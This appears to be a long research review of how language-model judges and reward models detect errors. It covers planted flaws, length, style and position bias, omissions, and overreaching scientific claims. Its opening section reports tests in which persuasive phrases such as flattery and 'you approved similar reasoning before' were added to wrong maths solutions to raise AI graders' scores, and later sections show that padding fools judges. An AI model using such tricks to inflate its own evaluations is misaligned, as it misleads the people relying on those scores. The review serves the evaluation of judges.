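Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, reversed the design by adding persuasive phrases to faulty reasoning that they otherwise left unchanged. GPT-4o wrote solutions to up to 540 mathematics problems from six collections, with deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, logic or notation. This experiment does use scores, since 14 language model judges graded the solutions from 0 to 5.

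The phrases used seven techniques. The paper analyses each one across four judges and six collections, giving 24 comparisons per technique. Its averages include only the comparisons in which the score rose, so the last column here averages all 24.

| Technique | What the phrase says | Comparisons with a rise | Average rise when the score rose | Average change overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | You approved similar reasoning before | 22 | 3.55% | +3.2% |
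| Reciprocity | I took care over this, so please grade it fairly | 23 | 2.34% | +2.2% |
| Identity | A logical model like you naturally agrees | 20 | 2.33% | +1.8% |
| Authority | A mathematics expert checked this | 18 | 2.49% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | Your expertise will recognise the reasoning | 16 | 1.21% | +0.4% |
| Majority | About 93% of people agree | 11 | 1.41% | −0.7% |
| Pity | This is imperfect, but I did my best | 7 | 0.89% | −1.0% |

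The effects are small. A 3.2% rise on a score of 3.5 is about a tenth of a point. Appeals to the majority and to pity lowered scores on average, and GPT-4o's average score across all seven techniques fell slightly. The largest rise, 53%, came from a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters on the smallest collection of 40 problems.

A bigger problem is that the four judges scored the faulty solutions high even without persuasive phrases, with averages between about 2.6 and 4.4 out of 5. The instructions also asked about clarity and completeness, so a wrong solution could deserve some marks, but GPT-3.5's average of 4.4 suggests that the mistakes barely affected its scores.

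Hwang and colleagues report no control edit, such as a neutral sentence of the same length. Some of the phrases are also relevant to the marking criteria. The reciprocity phrases describe the solution as clear and well organised, while the pity phrases mention flaws, so a judge could be responding to these descriptions rather than to the emotional appeal.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), a later experiment, tested 41 persuasion techniques on 14 judges that read images as well as text. It found no correlation between how rhetorical the explanations were and how far they misled the judges. In one version of the test, threats, the most rhetorical technique, lowered the judges' performance by 15.2 percentage points, and dense information, the least rhetorical, lowered it by 14.4. The most effective techniques also often differed between judges, so the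 ranking of phrases in the mathematics experiment may not hold for other judges.

The mathematics experiment also lacks a sound counterpart, because the researchers didn't add the phrases to correct solutions. The results therefore don't show whether the phrases made the judges worse at separating right from wrong. Making judges choose between a correct answer and a flawed one tests this more clearly. In a smaller test, a Qwen model compared two faulty solutions to each of 100 problems. Adding a consistency phrase to one of them raised its share of wins from 36% to 42%, and almost all of the increase came from a drop in ties.

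Telling the Qwen judge to ignore persuasion reduced the effect of some phrases but not others, and asking it to explain its reasoning tended to increase the effect. The reasoning model o4-mini gave the faulty solutions lower scores than GPT-4o did, averaging 1.57 and 1.37 on the two collections where Hwang and colleagues tried it, compared with GPT-4o's 3.06 and 2.58. The phrases raised o4-mini's first average by at most 0.07 points, and six of the seven techniques lowered its second.

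## Language model judges choosing between a correct answer and a flawed twin

The judges in the experiment by Hwang and colleagues gave high marks to faulty mathematics solutions, but had no correct ones to grade for comparison. Other tests give a judge both a correct answer and a version with a planted error. In the most detailed of these tests, from October 2026, most judges picked the correct answer more than 90% of the time for most types of error. That figure depends heavily on who wrote the errors, how long the flawed answer was and which answer came first.

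### Tests from 2024

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, had GPT-4 Turbo answer about 500 questions and instructions and add flaws to its answers. Their test, FBI, contains 1,884 flawed answers in 22 categories, such as a wrong formula or a missing fact, and 516 control edits, such as paraphrases. Graduate students checked the flawed answers by hand. Five judge models missed more than half of the flaws on average. Reasoning errors were easier to catch, though GPT-4 Turbo still missed between 22% and 43% of them, depending on the prompt, when it had no correct answer to refer to.

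*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested judges for 12 biases with a method called CALM. One of the biases, "fallacy oversight", is accepting bad reasoning because the final answer is right. The paper's example is the argument that 3.8 is larger than 3.11 because it has fewer digits. Six judges compared two answers before and after a model added a fallacy to one, and they kept their original choice 91.7% to 98.5% of the time.

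Ye and colleagues count an unchanged choice as a success. But in their general design they edit the answer that was already worse, so a judge that never noticed the fallacy would also keep its choice. The high rates therefore don't show that the judges detected fallacies.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested nearly 40 of the reward models that developers use in training. In one example, a correct sentence says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the sentence wrong but lowered one model's score only from 4.48 to 4.47. Adding a remark about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised the score to 4.66.

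RM-Bench has three versions of every correct and incorrect answer: a short one, a detailed one, and a detailed one with headings and other formatting. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect version gives nine pairs per question. These are the results for three of the models:

| Reward model | Correct answer is more elaborate | Same style | Incorrect answer is more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
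| Skywork-Reward 8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Skywork had the best average of all the models, but it did worse than chance when the incorrect answer was more elaborate, scoring 28.4% on mathematics and 30.7% on code. SOLAR shows the opposite pattern, apparently because it prefers plain answers, and this preference probably accounts for part of its 69.4% in the hardest condition. The same-style column is the fairest measure of whether a model can detect errors.

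Even that column mixes different kinds of pairs. For the factual questions, a model inserted errors into correct answers. For mathematics and code, the researchers paired a successful attempt by GPT-4o with a failed one, and two attempts can differ in many ways.

### Four errors in 2,092 answers

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, studied which kinds of error a judge misses. They built a set of pairs called JudgerEva-Standard from 2,092 questions with known answers: 540 about common misconceptions, 356 school mathematics problems, 296 law questions, and 300 each from medicine, college science and a test on logical fallacies.

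GPT-4o expanded the short multiple-choice answers into explanations of three to five sentences. It then wrote a flawed version of each correct answer, using one of four types of error. This invented example shows all four:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Correct | Aspirin makes platelets less sticky, which usually lowers the risk of another clot in patients without a bleeding disorder. |
| Fabricated fact | Aspirin makes artery walls thicker, which usually lowers the risk of another clot in patients without a bleeding disorder. |
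| Reversed logic | Aspirin usually lowers the risk of another clot, which makes platelets less sticky in patients without a bleeding disorder. |
| Overclaim | Aspirin makes platelets less sticky, which always prevents another clot in patients without a bleeding disorder. |
| Omitted qualification | Aspirin makes platelets less sticky, which usually lowers the risk of another clot. |

Each type of error appears in 523 pairs. GPT-4o also rated how subtle each error was, from 1 to 5, and rewrote answers that scored below 4, up to three times. One of the researchers checked by hand the 431 answers that still scored below 4 and kept them.

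Li and colleagues report no human check of the other 1,661 pairs. Some of those labels could well be wrong, since annotators in the study by Chen and colleagues rejected about one planted flaw in seven. But several judges chose the answer labeled correct in 99% of the pairs with reversed logic or overclaims, which means few of the labels on those pairs can be wrong.

The two answers in a pair are not always closely matched. In the 896 pairs built from mathematics problems and questions about misconceptions, the correct answer is the source's own text, and GPT-4o wrote only the flawed one. The researchers also don't report a length limit for the original pairs or a test using only surface features. In some pairs, judges could be using differences in style or length, which could help or hurt their accuracy.

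Two more versions of every pair, written by GPT-4o, test such influences directly. In the polished version, both answers are more formal and authoritative but stay within 20% of their original length. In the padded version, the flawed answer is about twice as long and the correct one is unchanged. This gave 6,276 pairs, and every judge saw each pair in both orders.

### Scoring the choices

The judges had to choose the answer that was "more accurate, complete, and reliable" and explain why. They could not declare a tie.

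For each type of error, the score is the share of correct choices in the original pairs, averaged over the two orders. Guessing would give 50%. The tests of style, length and position are stricter, because a judge gets credit for a pair only if it is right both times:

- For style, it must choose the correct answer in the original pair and the polished one.
- For length, it must do so in the original pair and the padded one.
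- For position, it must do so in both orders.

A judge that guessed independently each time would score 25% on these tests. A judge that always chose the first answer would score 50% for every type of error and 0% for position.

Requiring correct answers matters because a judge can be consistently wrong. GPT-4o-mini chose the same answer in both orders for 80.9% of pairs, but this included 61.0% where it chose the correct answer both times and 19.9% where it chose the flawed one both times.

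Li and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not one of the judges, check the explanations for 100 correct choices by each judge. Claude found that 622 of the 700 explanations (89%) identified the planted error. A person agreed with Claude on 110 of 120 explanations, although they could see its decisions. The explanations are good evidence that judges usually found the error when they chose correctly. The choices alone can't show this, because a judge might have picked the right answer for its style.

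### Results on the full set

| Judge | Fabricated fact | Reversed logic | Overclaim | Omission | Style | Length | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 99% | 99% | 86% | 94% | 93% | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 97% | 99% | 93% | 93% | 86% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 99% | 99% | 94% | 96% | 85% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 98% | 96% | 92% | 93% | 82% | 87% |
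| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 93% | 97% | 95% | 95% | 64% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 95% | 97% | 94% | 90% | 62% | 73% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67% | 88% | 94% | 95% | 83% | 51% | 61% |

Li and colleagues say that most judges exceed 90% on most conditions. Most did so on the four types of error and on style, but only one did on length and only two on position.

Reversed logic is the closest of the four errors to a plain failure of reasoning, and six of the seven judges caught it more than 90% of the time. The judges differed much more in how often they caught fabricated facts, probably because a judge can often spot reversed logic by reading carefully but may need outside knowledge to reject a false fact.

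Making the flawed answer longer lowered the judges' accuracy far more than making both answers sound authoritative. GPT-4o's accuracy averaged about 92% across the four types of error in the original pairs but was only 79% across all the versions, even though it had little trouble with the pairs made to sound authoritative. A developer who tested GPT-4o only on answers of natural length would have missed this weakness.

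### Selecting the hard pairs

High scores leave little room to compare judges, so Li and colleagues also looked at 245 pairs that at least one judge had got wrong when the correct answer came first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best overall on these pairs at 89.7%, ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5 at 80.5%. But Sonnet caught only 59.2% of the omissions, while Haiku caught 70.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 90.8% of overclaims and Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 72.4%.

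The differences are smaller than they appear in these numbers. The subset contains only 38 overclaims and 39 omissions. On all 523 overclaims, the two Gemini models differed by three points.

The selection is also circular, because the researchers used the judges' mistakes to choose the pairs and then used those pairs to grade the same judges. Suppose three judges each miss ten of 1,000 pairs, so each is 99% accurate, and no two miss the same pair. The hard subset is the 30 missed pairs, and each judge gets about 20 of them right, or 67%. Adding a fourth judge that misses 30 other pairs would raise the first three judges' accuracy to 83%, although they had not changed.

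Li and colleagues therefore made another subset without using the judges' mistakes. They sampled about 288 of the original pairs and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to make them harder by adding a minor flaw to the correct answer and one or two true statements to the flawed answer, while keeping the planted error. This worked for 139 pairs. Sonnet again had the highest overall accuracy, but its lead was smaller.

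| Judge | Omissions, full set (523) | Omissions, pairs a judge missed (39) | Omissions, rewritten pairs (30) | All rewritten pairs (139) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86% | 59.2% | 36.7% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 56.4% | 38.3% | 72.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 61.5% | 38.3% | 71.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93% | 70.5% | 33.3% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95% | 66.7% | 56.7% | 68.3% |
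| GPT-4o | 94% | 64.1% | 36.7% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95% | 62.8% | 51.7% | 51.1% |

The rewriting solves circular selection but makes the labels less certain. Judges now choose between an answer with a new flaw and an incomplete answer with extra information, and some readers might reasonably prefer the incomplete one. Five of the seven judges chose the incomplete answer more than 60% of the time. The researchers do not report having people check whether the answer labelled correct was still better.

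### Why the best judge missed omissions

The gap between Sonnet and Haiku on omissions disappears in the rewritten pairs. The full set gives better evidence that Sonnet is weak on omissions. Sonnet scored 86% on 523 pairs, with a 95% interval of about three points either way, and the next lowest judge scored 92%.

Judging from the paper's figures, Sonnet seems to have leaned towards the first answer when the only difference was a missing qualification, although it was the least sensitive to position overall. It made 1,046 choices about omissions, counting both orders, and got about 146 wrong. The 245 missed pairs include every pair that any judge got wrong when the correct answer came first, and only 39 of them are omissions. So Sonnet made at least 100 of its mistakes when the incomplete answer came first. It was wrong at least 19% of the time in that order, compared with at most 7% in the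 other.

Length might explain why weaker judges did better on omissions. Removing a qualification usually makes an answer shorter, so a judge that prefers longer answers will often choose the complete one without detecting the omission. The three judges that did worst on padded answers, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama, all chose the complete answer over the one with an omission 94% or 95% of the time. Sonnet did best on padded answers and worst on omissions. Across the seven judges, the rank correlation between accuracy on padded answers and accuracy on omissions was −0.75.

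The rewritten pairs provide some evidence against this explanation. Their flawed answers contain extra statements, which should have reduced or reversed any advantage in length, yet Llama and GPT-4o-mini still did best on omissions. With only 30 pairs, that result could easily be due to chance. Comparing the original pairs by length would be a better test.

### Seeing one answer or two

All of these judges saw the correct answer beside the flawed one, which can make an error much easier to find. A reader who sees "in patients without a bleeding disorder" in only one answer will wonder whether the omission matters, while someone reading only the shorter answer would have to think of the qualification unprompted. Many argument quality scorers grade one argument at a time, so their task is closer to reading the shorter answer alone.

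Doddapaneni and colleagues compared the two formats on the same edits. These are some of the results for GPT-4 Turbo:

| What the judge received | Writing flaws missed | Factual flaws missed | Instruction flaws missed | Reasoning flaws missed | Verdict unchanged by control edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 57% | 54% | 57% | 25% | 71% |
| One answer and a rubric | 85% | 73% | 80% | 33% | 96% |
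| Two answers, a quality to judge and rules | 64% | 42% | 61% | 32% | 72% |
| One answer and a correct reference answer | 26% | 11% | 49% | 4% | 63% |

Seeing two answers helped with factual errors but not with the other types. When scoring answers singly, GPT-4 Turbo changed its score for 43% of answers with writing flaws, but also for 29% of the controls, which had only harmless edits. Many of the apparent detections may therefore have come from unstable scoring.

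The rubric made the judge steadier but less sensitive. One reason may be that the rubric prompts used a 1-to-3 scale, which leaves little room to deduct marks for a small error. Extending the scale to 5 helped slightly.

The results with a reference answer have to be read differently, because a flaw counted as missed only if the judge gave full marks. Llama 3 70B missed no more than 5% of any type of flaw by this measure. But it gave full marks to only 13% of the harmless edits, so it missed few flaws mostly because it was strict.

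Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) show in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that omissions are hard to catch without the complete version for comparison. They tested judges on notes that AI systems might write after a medical consultation. The judge read the transcript and one note at a time. The researchers then compared the judge's scores for the flawed note and the correct version, counting ties as half.

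Eight versions of a judge built on a GPT model scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when it contained added or altered information. When information was missing, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The version best at ranking the pairs flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions as faulty, but also 6.5% of the correct ones. Two of the versions showed the same pattern when built on a Gemini model instead.

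The judges in JudgerEva-Standard caught 86% to 95% of omissions, and seeing both answers probably explains part of the difference from the medical note results. The medical notes were also longer and often repeated the missing fact elsewhere, and the GPT judges had no chance to reason before answering. Fox and colleagues improved detection by having the judge first list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each was in the note. One version of this method caught 24.6% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the correct notes. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

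A similar method might help with arguments. A judge could list what the conclusion needs, such as a comparison group, and then check whether the argument provides it.

Comparing two answers side by side can also reveal preferences that don't show up when each is scored alone. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs. When GPT-5 scored each answer separately on a scale of 0 to 100, it used only about 20 different scores, so many answers tied. When it compared the answers directly, it almost always chose one, and its accuracy ranged from 66.3% when they were close in quality to 94.1% when they were far apart.

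But a forced choice can make a trivial preference look decisive. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small GPT models gave pairs of answers average scores that differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. The models still picked winners when comparing the answers directly, but often changed their choices when asked again. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites evidence that direct comparisons agree better with human judgments but are more easily influenced by length and tone.

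The test format can change which judge looks best. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tested judges on computer-checkable mathematical proofs with planted errors. One model scored 36.4% when it graded proofs separately, but 0.8% when it saw two proofs together and had to choose the correct one in both orders. Another model's score rose from 18.9% to 32.0% with the same change in format.

### Planted errors, real errors and newer judges

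GPT-4o wrote all the flaws in the main set, and they may have been easy to spot. Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new flawed answers for 200 of the questions, using the same instructions. GPT-4o rated the new errors about as subtle as the old ones, but every judge was less accurate on the new ones, for every type of error. Accuracy on fabricated facts fell by 22 to 40 percentage points. The judges ranked much the same except on omissions, so the comparisons between judges are more reliable than the scores.

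GPT-4o does not seem to have gained an advantage from judging its own errors. It came sixth of the seven judges overall.

Real mistakes may also be harder to catch than planted ones. Li and colleagues gave the same judges 350 pairs from JudgeBench, a test in which one model wrote both answers in each pair and only one is right. On its reasoning questions, Sonnet chose correctly 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 62.8%, far below their 99% and 95% on planted reversals of logic. The questions are different and probably harder, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of planting the error, but it does show that a judge can be excellent at spotting reversed logic in a short explanation and much less reliable with difficult reasoning.

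All of these tests use questions with known answers. A judge can solve a mathematics problem itself and reject the answer that differs from its own, without following the explanation. It can rarely do this with arguments about school start times or the death penalty. Even the 300 questions from the test on logical fallacies have set answers, so they mainly test knowledge about fallacies.

Newer judges have been tested on other tasks. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, asked ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, to mark 600 answers to very difficult questions as correct or incorrect. The models averaged 96.5% accuracy, but the researchers had given them the right answers, so they mainly had to decide whether two answers matched. The accuracy figure is also partly circular, because for 553 of the 600 answers the researchers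 accepted whatever verdict at least 90% of the judge configurations agreed on. They resolved the other 47 by hand.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 judges compare answers in 50,013 pairs from 17 collections, including RM-Bench, both overall and on particular qualities such as clarity and factual accuracy. When two judges preferred different answers overall, they still agreed 91.5% of the time about which was more harmful, but only 64.2% of the time about which was more factually accurate. Judges therefore often differ about the facts as well as about how much style matters.

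## Language model judges rating scientific claims that overreach

In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the correct answer over an overclaiming version 99% of the time. Chen and colleagues, in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, had the same model grade scientific sentences. When they edited a sentence to claim more than its evidence allowed, Haiku's verdict changed only 56% of the time, and the average for seven judges was 32%.

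Chen and colleagues conclude that language model judges are steady but often don't measure what they are supposed to. Their results clearly show that the judges are steady, but the judges' low sensitivity to changes is harder to interpret, because a judge can notice a change and still give the same verdict.

### Invariance and sensitivity

Chen and colleagues write J(x) for a judge's verdict on a text x, and Tx for the text after an edit T. In this notation, invariance and sensitivity are two probabilities:

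> invariance: S = P[J(x) = J(Tx)], for edits that leave soundness as it was

> sensitivity: R = P[J(x) ≠ J(Tx)], for edits that change soundness

An ideal judge would score 1 on both. Here are five imaginary judges that fall short:

| Judge | S | R | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its verdict | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Changes its verdict after every edit | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Changes its verdict at random, half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
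| Steady but unresponsive | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Responsive but unstable | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

The first two judges ignore soundness completely, yet each would look flawless to a researcher who tested only one of the two measures.

Averaging the two measures doesn't solve the problem. An equal average exposes the first three judges, because any judge whose changes are unrelated to soundness gets exactly 0.5. But it can't separate the last two, which have opposite faults. Unequal weights can be worse. If invariance counts for 80% of the total, the judge that never changes its verdict gets 0.8 and outscores a judge that gets 0.75 on both measures.

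Whether an edit is harmless depends on what the judge is grading. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) note in *SANE* that a formatting change may not matter to a judge of factual faithfulness but can matter to a judge of professionalism. Extra relevant detail should lower a concision score and may raise a coverage score. Their software therefore generates tests for each scorer from a description of it. For faithfulness, these tests ranked 11 judge models similarly to a human-labelled benchmark (rank correlation 0.852).

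Doddapaneni and colleagues gave judges both planted flaws and harmless paraphrases in 2024, and Dev and colleagues built both kinds of test into their harness. Chen and colleagues' statement that, to their knowledge, nobody had measured the sensitivity of judges before is therefore too strong. Their experiment does add human decisions about which version of each sentence overreaches, and a fairer way to compare judges.

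Its measure of sensitivity, R, differs from pair accuracy because it counts a changed verdict in either direction. A judge that gave the overreaching sentence a better verdict than the original would count as sensitive.

### Turning grades into verdicts

The judges gave grades, and the researchers turned these into verdicts by choosing a cut-off. The choice matters a great deal. Suppose a judge gives an original sentence 8 out of 10, a paraphrase 7 and an overreaching version 6:

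| Pass mark | Verdict on the paraphrase | Verdict on the overreaching version |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 6.5 | Unchanged | Changed |
| 7.5 | Changed | Changed |

The same three grades can make the judge look unresponsive, ideal or unstable, depending on the pass mark. Over hundreds of edits, each pass mark gives one value of S and one of R, and plotting these pairs produces a curve. Medical researchers use a similar curve, called an ROC curve, to show how a test's detection rate rises as they allow more false alarms.

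Comparing judges at a single arbitrary point on each curve can be misleading. Suppose judge A changes its verdict after 90% of overreaching edits and 90% of harmless ones. Judge B uses a lenient pass mark and changes its verdict after 10% of overreaching edits and 5% of harmless ones. Judge A has a far higher R, but only judge B's changes depend on soundness.

Chen and colleagues therefore compared judges at similar levels of invariance. They required S to be at least 0.90, and the actual values ranged from 0.906 to 0.979. The values match only loosely because a judge that uses few grades has few possible cutoffs.

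### Seven judges and 342 edits

The experiment used single scientific sentences, and separate model families wrote the edits, checked them and judged the results. Chen and colleagues say the sentences cover four domains but don't name the domains. After the annotators' checks, 246 overreaching edits of seven kinds remained, along with 96 control edits of three kinds.

The examples in this table are invented. They all start from the sentence "In warm water, the coating may have slowed rust on some steel boats."

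| Edit | Example | Number | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier | "some" becomes "most" | 31 | 44.5% |
| Neighbouring subject added | "boats" becomes "boats and bridges" | 25 | 44.5% |
| Observation becomes a general fact | "may have slowed" becomes "may slow" | 26 | 35.8% |
| Wider population | "steel boats" becomes "metal boats" | 34 | 29.9% |
| Condition removed | "In warm water" disappears | 33 | 37.9% |
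| Intensifier added | "slowed" becomes "greatly slowed" | 49 | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed | "may have slowed" becomes "slowed" | 48 | 21.0% |
| Control: clauses reordered | "In warm water" moves to the end | 22 | 8.4% |
| Control: more formal style | "slowed" becomes "retarded" | 54 | 5.3% |
| Control: new formatting | The sentence becomes a bullet point | 20 | 2.9% |

Averaged over the seven judges, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319. Harmless edits therefore changed 5.5% of verdicts and overreaching edits changed 31.9%, a gap of about 26 percentage points. The judges clearly responded differently to the two kinds of edit, but they kept the same verdict after about two thirds of the overreaching edits.

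Judges varied widely around the average. In this table, "scope" refers to the first four edits in the list above, which widen a claim, and "strength" refers to the next three, which make it firmer. The last two columns show how many usable cut-offs each judge's grades allowed and how often the judge repeated its grade for the same sentence.

| Judge | S | R | R, scope | R, strength | Usable cut-offs | Same grade again |
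|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 | 9 | 41% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 | 7 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 | 6 | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 | 4 | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 | 9 | 68% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 | 2 | 98% |
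| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 | 6 | 97% |

Haiku was six times as sensitive as Llama 4 Scout. Most of these judges are their developers' smaller, cheaper models and none is a flagship, so we can infer little from the results about how the strongest current models would do, though Chen and colleagues say the low average isn't due to a weak selection of judges.

### Wider claims and firmer claims

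Chen and colleagues define scope as how many situations a claim covers, and strength as how confidently it is stated for each of them. Changing "some steel boats" to "most steel boats" widens the scope. Changing "may have slowed" to "slowed" increases the strength without changing which boats the claim covers.

*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives each claim in a research paper a single overstatement score from 0 to 1, which covers both the claim's strength and its scope. This is simpler than scoring the two separately, but a single score can't show when a judge notices one kind of overstatement and misses the other.

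The seven judges changed their verdicts after 38.3% of scope edits and 26.2% of strength edits, a difference of 12.1 percentage points. Every judge changed its verdict more often after scope edits, though for Llama 4 Scout the difference was only 0.3 percentage points.

Before the experiment, Chen and colleagues predicted a difference of 0.33 and said they would treat anything below 0.10 as a refutation. The measured difference was only slightly above 0.10. Its 95% interval runs from 0.052 to 0.189, so the true difference could be below 0.10, although it is probably above zero.

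They also call 0.121 a lower bound because the judges may be biased toward longer sentences. Longer sentences got slightly higher grades, and scope edits usually made sentences longer, which should have partly hidden the overreach. But longer sentences may also contain more conditions and hedges, and so deserve higher grades. The correlations between length and grade were between 0.025 and 0.114, too weak to support either argument much. More usefully, the difference had the same sign whether edits lengthened the sentence (0.149) or shortened it (0.073).

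A bigger uncertainty is whether the result applies to scope and strength in general or only to these seven kinds of edit. There are 35 ways to divide the seven kinds into a group of four and a group of three. Using the average for each kind, three of these divisions, including the one in the paper, give a difference at least this large in the same direction. Confidence intervals based on resampling sentences don't capture this uncertainty, because every resample uses the same seven kinds of edit.

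The division between scope and strength edits is also debatable. Chen and colleagues count removing a condition as a strength edit, but deleting "In warm water" makes the claim cover cold water too, which looks like a change of scope. With condition removals counted as scope edits, the judges changed their verdicts after about 38% of scope edits and 22% of strength edits, which widens the difference to 16 percentage points. Chen and colleagues report that a similar regrouping explains more of the variation between kinds of edit than their original grouping does (50% against 40%). They chose it after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on new data. The regrouping suggests that the judges' verdicts mostly stayed the same when only hedges or intensifiers changed.

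The two faults are also easy to mix up when writing examples. The paper's own introductory example of a wider claim changes "this basin" to "all basins" but also drops the word "may".

### Asking a model to be accurate

Chen and colleagues use the distinction to explain a puzzling result from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025). In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee analysed 4,900 summaries that ten language models wrote of scientific texts. Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with simply asking for a summary (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26).

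The effect of the accuracy instruction varied by model. DeepSeek drew broad conclusions from 46 of 100 medical abstracts with the simple request and from 87 with the accuracy instruction, though only 20 of the original abstracts contained one. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the number fell from 31 to 24.

The proposed explanation is that a model treats a request for accuracy as a request to sound certain. Its claims would then be narrower in scope but stronger, because it would drop the hedges and conditions that sound like doubt. A measure that combines scope and strength could therefore rise overall.

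Chen and colleagues say in their abstract that scope and strength moved in opposite directions, but later in the paper they explain that they have not run this experiment. The figures they give, a fall of 0.09 for scope and a rise of 0.14 for strength, are predictions.

The prediction also fits the original result poorly. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped words such as "many" or "75%", changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. The first two are changes of scope in Chen and colleagues' scheme, so the accuracy instruction seems to have widened scope, but according to the explanation it should have narrowed scope. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't count dropped hedges, so their results can't show what happened to strength, though they note that many of the broad claims still contained words such as "may" and "suggests".

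### A coarse scale or a distant threshold

A judge may detect an overreach but leave its verdict unchanged because its rating scale is too coarse to record a small loss of soundness. This could explain the unchanged verdicts of GLM 4.7 Flash, whose grades allowed only two usable cut-offs. It can't explain those of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had as many cut-offs as Haiku but less than half its sensitivity, or Llama 4 Scout, which had as many cut-offs as Gemini.

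Coarse grades do hide some of what a judge can distinguish. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model grade pairs of chatbot answers separately. This is how often its grades agreed with GPT-4's preference:

| Scale | Preferred answer graded higher | Tie | Preferred answer graded lower |
|---|---|---|---|
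| 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |

The longer scale broke many of the ties, mostly correctly, but it also produced more wrong rankings. With ties counted as half correct, accuracy rose only from about 71% to 75%. More grades are not always better. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the closest match between model and human ratings on a scale from 0 to 5. Dev and colleagues suspect that their judges were less stable on essays than on safety questions because essays required a mark from 1 to 6 instead of a yes or no.

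The cut-off is probably a bigger problem than the scale. If a judge lowers a claim's grade from 9 to 7 and the pass mark is 5, it has detected the overreach, but the result still counts as a failure under R. Chen and colleagues report how often verdicts changed but not how much the grades changed. They planned a test with a larger set of possible verdicts but have not run it.

Ludwick and Hsiao compare the two scores instead. One of their tests adds a belittling remark without swearing to a neutral text and requires that the toxicity score not fall by more than a small allowance for noise. A scorer that gave every text the same score would pass, so their method also tests whether a scorer uses the full range of its scale.

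Haiku's 99% in the experiment by Li and colleagues also suggests that the cut-off matters, since even a small difference can decide a forced choice. That experiment used different texts, though, and its overclaims may have been more blatant, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A side result in the new paper seems to point the other way. The model that checked the edits saw both sentences together, yet it judged that the second claimed more in only 24.1% of 957 scope pairs and 8.8% of 794 strength pairs. Chen and colleagues present this as a second sign that models are worse at noticing strength. But in their published prompt, they ask whether the second sentence's scope is "broader, narrower, or same", and by their own definition a strength edit doesn't change scope, so "same" was a fair answer for the strength pairs. The low figure for scope pairs is harder to dismiss, although no person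 had checked that those edits worked.

### Disagreement about the right verdict

Judges might also notice the change and consider the new claim acceptable. James and colleagues say overstatement is a matter of degree on which people can legitimately disagree. When two evaluators with doctoral-level training rated 30 claims, the agreement between human and model ratings was 0.62, where 1 is perfect.

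Models may be more lenient than people. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compared ratings of scientific conclusions, including generics (unquantified statements such as "the drug reduces pain"). Language models rated them higher than laypeople and scientists did. The researchers accept that the models' readings may sometimes be appropriate. If so, a judge that gives the same verdict when a claim's wording changes from "slowed" to "slows" is not necessarily wrong.

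This explanation fits some edits better than others. Many of the edits that turned an observation into a general fact failed the annotators' check, and the 26 that passed may include some borderline cases.

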